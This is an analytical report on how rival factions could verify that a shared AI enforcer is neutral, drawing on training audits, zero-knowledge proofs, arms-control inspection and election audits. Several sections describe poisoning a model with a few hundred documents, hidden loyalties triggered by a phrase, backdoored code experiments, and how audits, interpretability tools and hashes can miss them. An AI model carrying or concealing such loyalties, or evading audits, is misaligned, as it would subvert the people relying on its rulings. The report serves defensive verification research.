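| | Choi and colleagues | Xia and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
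|---|---|---|---|
| Language models tested | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and Pythia models with up to 1 billion | Full audit at 7 billion, exact reruns at up to 14 billion | Up to 4 billion, with only some of the weights in training |
| Extra cost | 1.3% of the original training, plus any reruns | Training 13–50% slower at 7 billion, plus the audit | 14.3% in total when auditors check 5% of the run |
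| What the method relies on | An inspector who will keep the developer's data and weights secret | An auditor who can see the data and has matching chips and software | A committee with an honest majority, and a developer that fears losing money |

The last assumption is a poor fit for an enforcer. OVIG's auditors check only a small part of the run, and the developer forfeits a deposit if they catch it cheating. A deposit of about $493 was enough for the job that Su and colleagues modelled. But if the developer tampers with one stretch and has a 5% chance of being caught, the paper's formula, with its assumed false-alarm rate of 0.5%, requires a deposit of roughly 21 times what the developer gains from cheating. Nobody can afford that deposit if the gain is control of a country.

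Blue and Green could repeat all of their own fine-tuning instead of checking only a sample. The 100-step run in ReplayAudit took about six minutes on one graphics card. Even if teaching the constitution took a thousand times as long, each faction could repeat it in about four days.

Two states that wanted to keep a leading model secret couldn't hand over its weights for a rerun. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes rerunning small blocks of the training inside a secure chip on the developer's premises. Each block covers a few layers of the model for a few steps, and the chip releases only the result of the check. But this method has the same weaknesses as attestation.

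### Two rivals and a referee

If Blue and Green both rerun the enforcer's training from the same data and code but get different final weights, at least one has made a mistake or cheated. A referee can settle the dispute without repeating the run, using the same halving search that works for disputed rulings.

In a run of a million steps, the referee needs about 20 rounds of comparing the factions' hashes to find the first step where they disagree. The referee then runs only that step to see whose result is right.

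Gensyn's *Verde* is a system of this kind for machine learning. It depends on RepOps because, if training weren't exactly reproducible, two honest factions whose chips rounded numbers differently might disagree at the first step. When training is exactly reproducible, any disagreement is evidence of a fault, and one honest faction is enough to expose it. The factions also don't have to trust the referee much, since anyone with a suitable chip can repeat the disputed step.

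The method gives certainty, while sampling gives only a probability, but each faction has to pay for a complete training run. That would be cheap for fine-tuning, whereas two more runs of a leading model, with software several times slower, would cost billions of dollars.

The referee also can't settle a disagreement about which recipe the factions agreed on. If Green claims that the agreed data had 150 worked rulings and Blue claims that it had 151, rerunning a training step won't show who is right. The factions should therefore publish a hash of the data and code before training starts.

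### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could show that training followed the recipe without revealing the data or the weights, and nobody would have to rerun the training. Jin and colleagues reject this approach because it takes too much computation. They cite a system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single token of output from a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems prove a model's answers much faster, but proving how the model was trained takes far more computation than proving an answer.

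At FlashProve's 111 tokens a second, for example, one installation would need about 114 years to process OPEN-1B's 400 billion tokens. That would cover only the model's predictions, not the additional calculations that adjust its weights. Using more chips would shorten the time but wouldn't reduce the total cost. Three million tokens of fine-tuning would take under eight hours at the same rate, so small jobs seem much closer to practical.

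Existing training proofs mostly cover small jobs. Xia and colleagues cite two systems, VeriLoRA and VFT, for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Zero Knowledge Verification Frontier AI Training* proposes proofs for leading models and estimates that a usable first version, which would slow training by less than 10%, could be ready in about 36 months. It also lists 13 open research and engineering problems, so the estimate is best treated as a goal.

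A proof also covers only what its designers included. Xia and colleagues demonstrated this on a small checker that verifies each calculation in a training step. When they removed the part that identified the original model, a developer could substitute another model, do every calculation correctly, and go undetected. When they removed the part that tied each step to its data, the checker accepted undeclared data.

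### An accurate record of a poisoned recipe

If all of this works, Green has proof that the enforcer's weights came from the declared data and code. But the proof would be just as valid if the declared data included documents that teach loyalty to Blue, and anyone who repeated the training would get the same disloyal model. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude from their scope harmful data that the company has declared in advance. OVIG likewise takes the declared data as given.

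A saboteur may need very few such documents. In the Anthropic experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, about 250 were enough at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models train on more text, so the share of the data that had to be poisoned shrank as the models grew. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 leading models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than the smaller ones.

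They think the first result suggests that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. That goes further than the evidence, since leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The experiment also planted something far simpler than a broad loyalty, and a broad loyalty might take more examples. Still, a narrow loyalty with one trigger would be enough to win Blue an election.

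OPEN-1B's data contains 332 million documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, an inspector who picked documents at random would have to read almost four million to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. At a minute each, that would take seven and a half years of continuous reading, and the inspector would still have to recognise the document as poisoned. Software can search much faster, but it can also miss poisoned documents.

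The data can also favour one side even if it contains no bad documents. Gensyn assembled OPEN-1B's data from public collections and relied mainly on their makers' filtering. Two of those collections used trained classifiers to decide which web pages were good enough to keep. If a classifier had learned to rate Green's newspapers as low quality, the model would learn mostly from Blue's. Gensyn's record would still be complete and accurate, because the record begins after the filtering. As with Thompson's compiler, the fault comes from an earlier tool and doesn't appear in the material that people inspect. To extend the record back to the original web pages, somebody would also have to publish the rejected pages and details of how the classifiers were trained.

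An auditor can be certain which documents the model saw, but not what it learned from them, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

That certainty is still valuable, because a developer could otherwise show auditors a harmless set of data and train on another. Green knows that anything the model learned must have come from a fixed set of files, which Green can search again whenever somebody invents a better method. If the enforcer misbehaves years later, investigators can look for the documents that caused it and find out who supplied them.

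Suppose Green suspects that twelve of the worked rulings taught the enforcer to favour Blue. The factions could repeat the fine-tuning without those rulings and see whether the favouritism disappears. Because the training is reproducible, Blue couldn't attribute the difference to a change of chips or a new set of random numbers. Blue could still argue that removing any twelve rulings would have had a similar effect, so the factions should also try removing other sets of twelve.

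They could do this for the fine-tuning, because they would have the complete recipe and could afford to repeat it. For the original model, they would have to choose between a capable model and one with a complete training record. The most capable open models come without their training data, while OPEN-1B has a complete record but does no better than chance on an exam. If Blue and Green chose a capable model, they could verify every step that taught it the constitution, but they would still have to trust its developer about everything it had learned before.

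## Checks shared by parties that distrust each other

Suppose Blue's company trained the original model and agrees to let Green's experts examine it. Green suspects both the model and Blue's computers, which could report clean results whatever is in the weights. Blue suspects that Green's experts want to copy the model, or that they will bring a program that reports a problem in any model they run it on. Neither side can rely on instruments the other supplies.

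Arms-control specialists have worked on this double problem for decades. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes how it arises in nuclear inspections. The host, which owns the weapons, has to be satisfied that the measuring equipment won't give away secrets (certification). The inspecting side has to be satisfied that the readings are true (authentication). Either task is fairly simple alone, but doing both is hard because each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private before anyone uses it.

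### How to inspect a warhead without seeing it

A treaty that covered nuclear warheads in storage would need inspectors to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead and not a dummy. But a measurement detailed enough to expose a dummy could also reveal how the real weapon works. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) reports that fear of such leaks had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. Past treaties mostly avoided this problem. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreements between Washington and Moscow concentrated on dismantling missiles and bombers, which are easier to verify than warheads. New START, which expired in February 2026, did not count warheads in storage.

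One answer is an information barrier, a sealed system that takes the sensitive measurement and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on this approach from 1996 to 2002. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* describes equipment that would check, behind such a barrier, whether an object contained plutonium, which isotopes it contained and how much it weighed.

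However, the inspector then has to trust the barrier. Its chips may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, so nobody can rule out hidden circuits that turn the light green on command. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger. Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier with no digital electronics in its measuring path. It uses about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to examine separately. It counts only the neutrons that arrive within agreed windows of time and displays the count on a row of lights. The raw signal, which might contain secrets, passes through only 15 of the components.

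The device could tell highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which served as the fake. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a doctored component, and that they have not addressed the detector, the cables or the neutron source.

MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design the equipment together and ban "black boxes", meaning any part that either side doesn't fully understand. The host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one at random for the inspection and takes at least one of the others home to dismantle. The host never has to let the inspector handle the device that measures the warhead, but can't know in advance which device that will be.

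Suppose the host delivers ten devices, five of them rigged. If the inspector uses one and dismantles another, the host succeeds when the device in use is rigged and the dismantled one is not. The chance of that is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If the inspector dismantles three, the host's best plan is to rig only two, and its chance of success falls to about 13%. This assumes that dismantling a rigged device always exposes it, and that nobody swaps the chosen device before the inspection. MacArthur and colleagues warn that guarding the devices could be cumbersome and expensive, and that the practical details of random selection are poorly understood. Their method also assumes that both governments want the treaty to work.

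### The zero-knowledge protocol

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggested a way to avoid collecting the secret measurement at all. They introduce it with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals are equal, the bags almost certainly held the same number. Bob learns almost nothing about that number, because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

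The version the three published in 2014, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, applies the idea to neutrons. An inspector fires a neutron beam through a warhead at a bank of detectors, where passing neutrons leave countable bubbles. Suppose that at one position the beam would produce 1,000 bubbles with nothing in the way, but only 300 through a real warhead. Before the inspection, the host privately loads that detector with the missing 700 bubbles, so a real warhead brings the total to 1,000. The inspector sees about 1,000 at every position, as if no object had been there, and so learns nothing about the warhead's shape. A dummy that let through enough neutrons for 450 bubbles would bring the total to 1,150, and random variation would rarely explain a difference that large.

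The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit the dummy. To prevent this, the inspector has a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one the inspector picked from a deployed missile. The host supplies a loaded set of detectors for each object, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. With one genuine warhead and one dummy, a cheating host has a 50% chance of getting the pairing it needs in each round, and about a 3% chance of going undetected through five rounds.

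Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea with blocks of aluminium and steel instead of warheads. The method confirmed a matching arrangement of blocks and could detect altered ones. They also worked out the odds for an inspection of ten objects in which nine are dummies and the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time. The host succeeds if the one honest set of detectors happens to meet the one genuine warhead, which has a chance of 1/10, or if it doesn't and the test misses the mismatch:

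1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10) = 0.19

They suggest that a 19% chance of success might be low enough to deter a host, and repeating the test would lower it.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the protocol in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* and found several weaknesses. The protocol proves only that the objects are alike, so without an authentic reference warhead, they could all be identical empty containers. A computer can repeat a test in almost no time, but each neutron measurement could take hours. A failed test can also leak secrets. If the beam shut off early, for example, the inspector would see the bubbles that the host had loaded and could work out the warhead's shape from them.

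### What carries over to a model

Blue and Green could use much of the procedure for the machines around the enforcer. They could jointly buy forty identical computers, let Green choose which ones run the model, and let each faction take some of the others apart. They could do the same with the auditors' test machines. MacArthur and colleagues expect a host to behave better if it will soon be the inspector in the other country. Blue and Green would have a similar incentive, since each would be host and inspector at the same time.

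The ban on black boxes is harder to keep. Both sides can easily read a list of test questions, but not a sparse autoencoder. If Green brought one to the audit, Blue would have to trust millions or billions more unreadable numbers. The factions could train the auditing tools together, or each could run its own tool and show the other its work. Kowitt and colleagues replaced the computer with a few hundred parts, but the factions couldn't do the same because a language model needs far too much arithmetic.

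Green can't learn anything about the model itself from random selection. Selecting devices at random can expose rigged ones because they differ from honest ones, but every copy of the enforcer has the same weights, so if one copy is loyal to Blue, they all are.

The biggest difference is the lack of a reference known to be genuine. An inspector can reasonably assume that a warhead on a deployed missile is real, because its owner relies on it to work. The factions have no similar way to find a neutral model. Even if Blue's ministries used a model every day, that would show only that it was good for Blue, which would also be true of a disloyal enforcer. If the factions did have a model they knew to be neutral, they could compare its hash with the enforcer's and wouldn't need a zero-knowledge protocol.

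Unlike a warhead, a model may also be able to detect that it is being inspected, and agreeing on a definition of neutrality is harder than agreeing on what plutonium is. The precedent is therefore much more useful for questions about the instruments and computers than for predicting what the model would do in a disputed election.

### Shulman's account of early and late AI

In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shulman argued that rivals' ability to verify an AI depends on how widely people understand the technology. He thinks the problem looks relatively easy in a society where AI science is mature and covered in textbooks, because each party can train its own system and take advice from it instead of relying on a rival's model.

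The hard period comes earlier, when one state or company is well ahead. Suppose the leader offers a deal on safety rules and a share of the profits. The party that is behind has limited ability to assess the leader's model, and the leader may be reluctant to hand over the weights because much of its bargaining power comes from them. Shulman compares this to Windows. Russia or China can search it for backdoors that would help American intelligence, and stop buying it if they find one, but they can't reliably find them all.

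His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that both parties could inspect all the training data and then retrain the model themselves to confirm that they got the same weights. Shulman thought this too optimistic. People have deliberately put vulnerabilities into open-source programs whose code anyone could read. In his view, even a record of every change to the code and every meeting of the programmers might not be enough. But he agreed that it would help, since a saboteur who has to produce a long, detailed record has more chances to make a mistake.

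He also suggested that the weaker party could use its own model to cross-examine the stronger one. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so a less capable model may be able to catch a more capable one in a lie if the stronger model must follow strict rules about evidence and consistency. He mentioned an experiment connected with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to write working programs with hidden backdoors while researchers tested ways to get correct programs without them. The researchers made some progress but didn't catch everything.

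Green could apply this to the enforcer by using its own model to question every step of a ruling. If Blue's decree cited a river gauge, for example, Green could use the model to ask why the enforcer accepted that gauge but rejected a similar one last year. This could expose a bad ruling, but it wouldn't show how the enforcer would rule in a case that hadn't arisen. The questioning would be weakest where the constitution allowed two readings, because a disloyal enforcer could defend either without lying.

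For people who can't judge the technical evidence, Shulman wants each faction's trusted representatives to help create, train or audit the model. He compares them to American election supervisors, who have to include members of both parties because a referee from only one party is not very credible. He also wants a large supermajority to approve the motives of any AI that could act as police or army.

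Brundage and colleagues take the usual view that auditors should be free from political influence, whereas Shulman's representatives are useful partly because of their politics. For Blue and Green, partisans seem the better choice. An auditor from neither faction would be another third party that both had to trust, and Blue could try to bribe that auditor. Green's expert has a strong motive to look for signs that the enforcer is loyal to Blue, but also a motive to invent them. The factions should therefore count an accusation only if the auditor provides evidence that the other side can reproduce.

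### Building the enforcer together

If neither side will accept a model that the other made, they can try to make one jointly. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes joint design. In MacArthur and colleagues' version for arms control, both parties work on the design, share as much of the manufacturing and testing as they can, and keep identical reference copies of the finished device. Blue and Green could similarly choose the data together, have an engineer from each side approve every change to the code, and each keep a full copy of everything that went into the model.

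This has an advantage over auditing a finished product, because Green sees each ingredient before it goes in. If a Blue engineer proposes twelve extra worked rulings, Green can ask why. Two states also wouldn't have to reveal the weights of their existing models, since the shared system would be new.

Arms control offers encouragement but little proof that parties who distrust each other can build shared checks. According to MacArthur and colleagues, a project to build a plutonium-measuring system called AVNG only partly demonstrated joint development. From 2010 to 2015, Britain and Norway worked on an information barrier as part of the United Kingdom-Norway Initiative, which aimed to learn how to build technology that both parties could continue to trust. Those devices check narrow facts about radioactive material and are far simpler than a language model.

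Joint construction has other problems:

- The stronger side's engineers may be able to hide something that the weaker side's engineers can't recognise. Approval by both sides protects Green only if Green's reviewer understands the change.
- Both sides may depend on the same outside suppliers. A fault in a chip, a compiler or a public collection of web pages would get past engineers from both factions.
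- The leader has to share some of its methods, or else accept a shared system that is weaker than its private one. If Blue's private AI is much more capable, it might find arguments that fool the enforcer, or ways to disable it.
- Both sides can build the system in good faith and still get a model with the wrong aims.

The parties must also settle who gives up power first. Suppose two states finish the shared system and agree to put their armies under it. If one hands over its army a day before the other, the second state could use that day to win a war. They could transfer control in small steps, with each side moving only after the other has, but they would have to be able to check every step. MacArthur and colleagues can assume that the parties are committed to their agreement, but the enforcer is supposed to work for parties that aren't.

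### A panel of separately built enforcers

The factions could install three enforcers from different builders instead of one shared model, and carry out the majority's ruling. Shulman mentions majority voting as a possible way to stop a backdoor in a single model from controlling the system's actions. The treasury would need something to count the votes, but this could be a simple circuit, much like the one Kowitt and colleagues built, that experts from both factions could inspect part by part.

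If each of the three enforcers has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that exactly two are compromised is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three are is 0.1%. A saboteur's chance of controlling a majority is therefore at most 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single enforcer. It would be lower if different saboteurs controlled some of the compromised models.

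If all three enforcers share one flaw, they fail together and the risk stays at 10%. An intermediate case would have a 5% chance of a flaw that affects all three, plus enough separate risk to bring each enforcer's total to 10%.

| | Three enforcers | Five enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| All risks independent | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% chance of a shared flaw, the rest independent | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| All risk from one shared flaw | 10% | 10% |

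Adding two more enforcers helps a lot if their risks are independent, but very little if they share a flaw. Blue and Green would do better to spend money on making the builders more different from each other than on hiring more of them.

Different companies' models have a lot in common. They are trained on much of the same public text, and some are trained on each other's output, as when DeepSeek's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. A few hundred poisoned web pages could therefore get into several builders' data at once. In the Thai bar exam study, 22 of the 26 models gave answers that matched or came close to the majority examiners' view of the disputed question. If the factions had picked three of those models at random, there would have been a 95% chance that at least two gave such answers. The panel's agreement would have looked like confirmation, though it might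 only have reflected similar training.

That is agreement on a disputed question, which isn't quite the same as making the same mistake. The factions could measure shared mistakes directly. Suppose two enforcers each get 50 of 1,000 sealed test cases wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong in 2.5 cases on average (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05). If they are both wrong in 30, the second enforcer is much less of a safeguard than it seems. Some of that overlap may come from cases that are hard for any enforcer, but the panel would still fail on them. The test would not detect a shared backdoor, since two models could make different everyday mistakes and still respond to the same secret phrase.

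Builders from rival countries may be a better choice. Noels and colleagues found that models' omissions tend to suit their home audiences, so models from rival countries are less likely to share the same slant. Companies in rival countries are also less likely to conspire, but they may still use the same chips and open-source software.

The choice of builders can also defeat the purpose of using several enforcers. If Blue's company builds one enforcer, Green's builds another, and each favors its maker, their votes cancel out in every dispute between the factions. The third enforcer then decides those disputes alone, so the factions again depend on one model. Green's best hope is that the third builder has no stake in the outcome, which is what the factions wanted from the original enforcer.

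A panel also gives a saboteur more targets. If each of three independent enforcers has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 27%. A single disloyal member can't overrule two honest ones that agree, but it can decide a case on which they split. Honest enforcers are most likely to split on vague clauses, and a decree postponing an election would probably rely on such a clause.

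The factions could require all three enforcers to approve an emergency decree. A saboteur would then have to corrupt all three to get an unlawful decree approved, and the chance of that is 0.1% if the risks are independent. But a single enforcer loyal to Green could block relief money during a real flood. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a delay would be, so the factions could set different rules for different decrees, such as a majority for relief payments and unanimity for anything that affects an election.

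### What is ready now

Researchers have also studied how rival states could verify AI agreements in general. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that this resembles verifying nuclear treaties in several ways, including the need to protect secrets, find dual-use equipment across a whole country and counter well-funded opponents. It adds that states are probably less willing to pay for costly verification of AI than of nuclear arms, because they currently give AI security a fairly low priority, though this could change.

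*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, says that researchers have proposed many mechanisms but have not made clear how to combine them so that each covers another's weak points, and have yet to examine many practical questions in detail.

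Most of this work is about whether a state is training or running AI that it promised not to. That is easier to verify than neutrality in one respect, because large-scale training needs many chips, which inspectors can look for, while an enforcer loyal to Blue needs no more space or electricity than a neutral one.

Brundage and colleagues give the clearest account of how close auditors are to satisfying a rival. They define four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies, and in January 2026 they estimated when each would be ready.

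| Level | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Rough cost | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months, mainly to question the model | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| 2 | At least several months, with partial access to the model's internals and interviews with staff | Sophisticated fraud and secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
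| 3 | Several years, with white-box access to every model and the training data | Collusion, or tampering with chips or monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous access for several independent teams, with inspections at short notice and destructive tests of chips | New methods of evasion and unknown weaknesses in cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

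The dates for the two highest levels assume that significant investment begins soon, and Brundage and colleagues call both dates uncertain. They say level 3 is now very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Level 4, which they call "treaty-grade", borrows from arms control. The audit teams would not all depend on the same tools or suppliers, the company would pay bounties to whistleblowers, and other experts would try to defeat the verification system.

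Blue and Green would need a level 4 audit. Brundage and colleagues say that when the stakes are very high, a very sceptical party who expects the company to exploit any chance to cheat would not rely on a level 3 audit. Green would be in that position if Blue's company built the enforcer.

Even level 4 would address some of Green's doubts better than others. Its methods are well suited to showing that nobody secretly retrained the enforcer, swapped it or tampered with the chips. Auditors could also inspect the weights and training data as much as they liked, but they would be using the same interpretability tools that have missed planted behaviours in experiments. More access and more teams would let them apply those tools thoroughly, though they would still need better tools to find a well-hidden loyalty.

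## Whether citizens can rely on checks they cannot perform

Very few of the people living under the enforcer could follow an audit of it, so even an audit that satisfied both factions' experts would mean little to most of them. In a case about voting machines, Germany's highest court considered whether it matters that citizens cannot follow such checks themselves.

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys, and each machine stored the votes on a memory module and counted them itself at the end of the day. A federal institute had tested sample machines, and Nedap declared that the others were identical. The interior ministry refused to make the test reports public, citing Nedap's company secrets.

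Two citizens complained. One pointed out that the checksums identifying each voting machine's software came from the software itself, so an altered program could display the expected values. An AI enforcer that reported its own hash would have the same weakness. The Bundestag unanimously rejected the complaints, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that using the machines had been unconstitutional in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009*. It held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

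The court reasoned that rigging a paper election takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas one altered program can falsify the votes on many machines. Officials could check that a Nedap machine had counted as many votes as there were voters, but not that it had credited each vote to the right party. The court said official tests, published source code and comparisons with an approved sample couldn't make up for this. Only specialists could assess the tests and the code, and the testing took place long before anyone voted.

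The judgment still allows voting computers if citizens have another way to check the result, such as a paper record that each voter sees and officials keep for a recount. According to the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines*, the 2005 Bundestag election was the last in which towns could use the old machines.

### The German standard applied to an enforcer

The court was writing about elections, which it regards as the basis of all other state authority. Nobody expects citizens to verify a judge's private reasoning. But an enforcer that could let a government postpone an election would have power over the election itself, so the German standard seems fair at least for such rulings.

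| Check | What an untrained citizen could do | What the citizen would have to take from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the decree and the ruling | Notice a plain breach, such as a decree that lasts forty days | Whether the evidence is genuine |
| Swap test | Write a dispute, exchange the names and compare the rulings | Whether a difference is more than chance |
| Commitments and proofs | Compare two printed hashes | Why a match matters, and what the proof covers |
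| Repeated training | See whether rival teams announce the same hash | Whether the training data was clean |
| Search for a secret loyalty | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

Only the first check comes close to meeting the standard, and only when the rule is clear. Comparing hashes, like comparing the number of votes with the number of voters, confirms something useful but not what people are worried about.

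The enforcer also has no equivalent of the paper ballot. A recount works because anyone can look at a ballot and see which party the voter chose, but no document can show in the same way whether a river that might flood next week is a "natural disaster".

Blue and Green could reduce the problem by drafting their most important rules so that anyone can recognise a violation. Their constitution already forbids emergency decrees that postpone an election. If the enforcer approved such a decree, citizens could tell that it had failed by checking the election date. Clear rules can be too rigid, since a real invasion might make voting impossible in some towns, but the factions could write a narrow exception. The German court similarly accepts postal voting, which the public can't fully observe, because it lets more people take part.

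### When it is reasonable to rely on experts

The Bundestag had argued that, as technology advances, people may presume that a system works if it has passed a special examination. People routinely presume this of jet engines, heart medicines and the encryption that protects their bank accounts, which hardly any of them can check, and it would be odd to call that reckless.

Public testing by rivals can make this reliance reasonable, as it did for encryption. In 1997 the American standards agency NIST invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new standard cipher. Fifteen teams published designs and spent years trying to break each other's, and in 2000 NIST chose a Belgian one. Someone who can't follow the mathematics can still understand that many capable rivals had the full design and a strong incentive to find flaws in it.

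But open methods don't help much if nobody acts on what they reveal. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. NIST withdrew the generator only in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that an American intelligence agency had planted the weakness.

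Citizens can also rely more on checks they cannot perform when failures are visible and penalized. When a medicine or an aircraft kills people, investigators can often trace the deaths to it, and the maker may have to pay. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, China's regulator grounded the model. Many other regulators did the same before the American one, which had delegated part of the approval work to Boeing employees. Boeing lost billions of dollars. Passengers who knew nothing about flight software benefited from several regulators, some of which had no reason to protect Boeing.

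Rival experts could check an enforcer using open methods, especially if each faction sends its own inspectors. But the enforcer's failures would be harder to see than an aircraft crash, because a ruling that wrongly accepts Blue's claim of an emergency looks just like a correct one to people who can't judge the evidence. Penalties might not work either, because if an auditor's mistake gave Blue lasting power, Blue would decide whether to punish the auditor. Relying on experts therefore seems reasonable for rulings about relief money, which later governments can correct, but much less so for rulings that decide who governs.

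### Common knowledge

Even citizens who believe the experts may not act on that belief unless they expect others to act too. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A technical report can convince many people separately without making its findings common knowledge.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the policing of rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. He argues that a democracy is stable only if officials find it in their interest to respect the limits on their power. Officials are more likely to respect those limits if they expect citizens to resist a violation together.

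Suppose a Blue government ignores the enforcer and postpones an election. People in the river towns and people on the plateau can each submit or resist by striking and withholding taxes. The government backs down only if both groups resist. In this invented example, each group loses 3 points if the postponement stands and 1 point if it resists.

| | Plateau resists | Plateau submits |
|---|---|---|
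| River towns resist | Each group loses 1 | River towns lose 4, plateau loses 3 |
| River towns submit | River towns lose 3, plateau loses 4 | Each group loses 3 |

Each group does better by resisting if the other resists, and by submitting if the other submits. If the river towns think the plateau will resist with probability *p*, their expected loss from resisting is *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. That is less than 3, their loss from submitting, only if *p* is more than one third.

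Now suppose that both groups have read the auditors' report and know that the postponement is unlawful, but each thinks there is only a 25% chance that the other has understood the report and will act on it. Both submit because neither expects the other to act, and the government gets away with a violation that both recognised.

Real violations may be even harder to resist because they rarely hurt everyone equally. Weingast says citizens have difficulty resolving such asymmetries without central direction. If the postponement harms only the plateau, the river towns have no immediate reason to resist it, and Blue can make them even less willing by sending them relief money. They might still resist if they expected to be the next victims.

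The factions have the same problem with an honest enforcer, since each faction obeys partly because it expects the other to obey. If only specialists believe the proof that the enforcer is sound, Blue may expect Green's voters to push their leaders to defy it.

A public check therefore has to be visible as well as technically sound. The factions' chief auditors could read out the same hash on live television, then run disputes written by citizens through the enforcer twice, swapping the names the second time. Viewers would learn what the auditors had concluded and that millions of others had seen it too.

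The broadcast would be weak evidence about the model, though. An enforcer with a hidden trigger would pass easily, and the broadcast would then encourage everyone to trust a disloyal machine. It should air only after the experts have finished their work, and they should use it to tell viewers what they could not check.

### False accusations of bias

Public checks also protect an honest enforcer from a faction that has lost, for example if Green's leaders announce that the enforcer is rigged after it correctly blocks a Green decree. The Federal Constitutional Court says that elections must be open to checking partly so that "unjustified suspicion can be refuted".

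If the losing side claims that the operator secretly swapped the model, anyone with the committed files and suitable computers can rerun the case. If it claims that the other side would have won the same dispute, newspapers can print the ruling beside the one given when the names are exchanged. But no available evidence can disprove a claim that the weights contain a loyalty too well hidden for anyone to find, so a dishonest loser would probably choose that claim.

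Citizens should take Green's accusation less seriously if Green often complains after fair defeats. Discouraging false accusations would therefore make true ones more believable. Suppose people think there is a 5% chance that the enforcer is disloyal to Green, and Green always complains when the enforcer cheats it. If Green also complains after 60% of its fair defeats, an accusation should raise their estimate only to about 8%. If Green complains after just 10% of its fair defeats, the estimate should rise to about 34%.

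Fining a faction for every accusation it couldn't prove would also discourage true accusations. It might be better for each faction to sign a public statement, before the enforcer takes office, listing the tests the faction accepts and the results it would count as bias. If Green's leaders had declared in March that the enforcer passed those tests, they would find it more embarrassing to call the enforcer an obvious fraud in November. They could still cite new evidence, and citizens could ask to see it.

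### What election audits suggest

Post-election audits are a useful test of whether public evidence can persuade losers, because ordinary people can understand them. In one common method, officials draw paper ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record. Suppose there are two candidates and the machines report that one leads by 2% of all ballots. If that candidate didn't win, the machines must have got at least 1% of the ballots wrong, since moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two votes. As with sampled rulings, 299 random checks would then have at least a 95% chance of finding an error.

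An audit needs to check about as many ballots for a city election as for a national one. Anybody who can read a ballot can watch the audit, though observers also need to know that nobody has tampered with the ballots since the vote.

After the 2020 presidential election, Georgia officials counted every ballot by hand because Joe Biden led Donald Trump by roughly 12,000 votes out of five million. The count, which a Republican official oversaw, turned up several thousand ballots that some counties had missed, but Biden had still won. Trump continued to claim that he had won Georgia, and in national polls long afterwards, most Republicans said they doubted that Biden's victory was legitimate.

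In Arizona, the Republican-led state senate hired a company called Cyber Ninjas, whose head had promoted claims of fraud, to review the vote in the state's largest county. The company's hand count gave Biden a slightly larger lead than the official result did. Trump used other parts of the company's report to argue that the election had been fraudulent.

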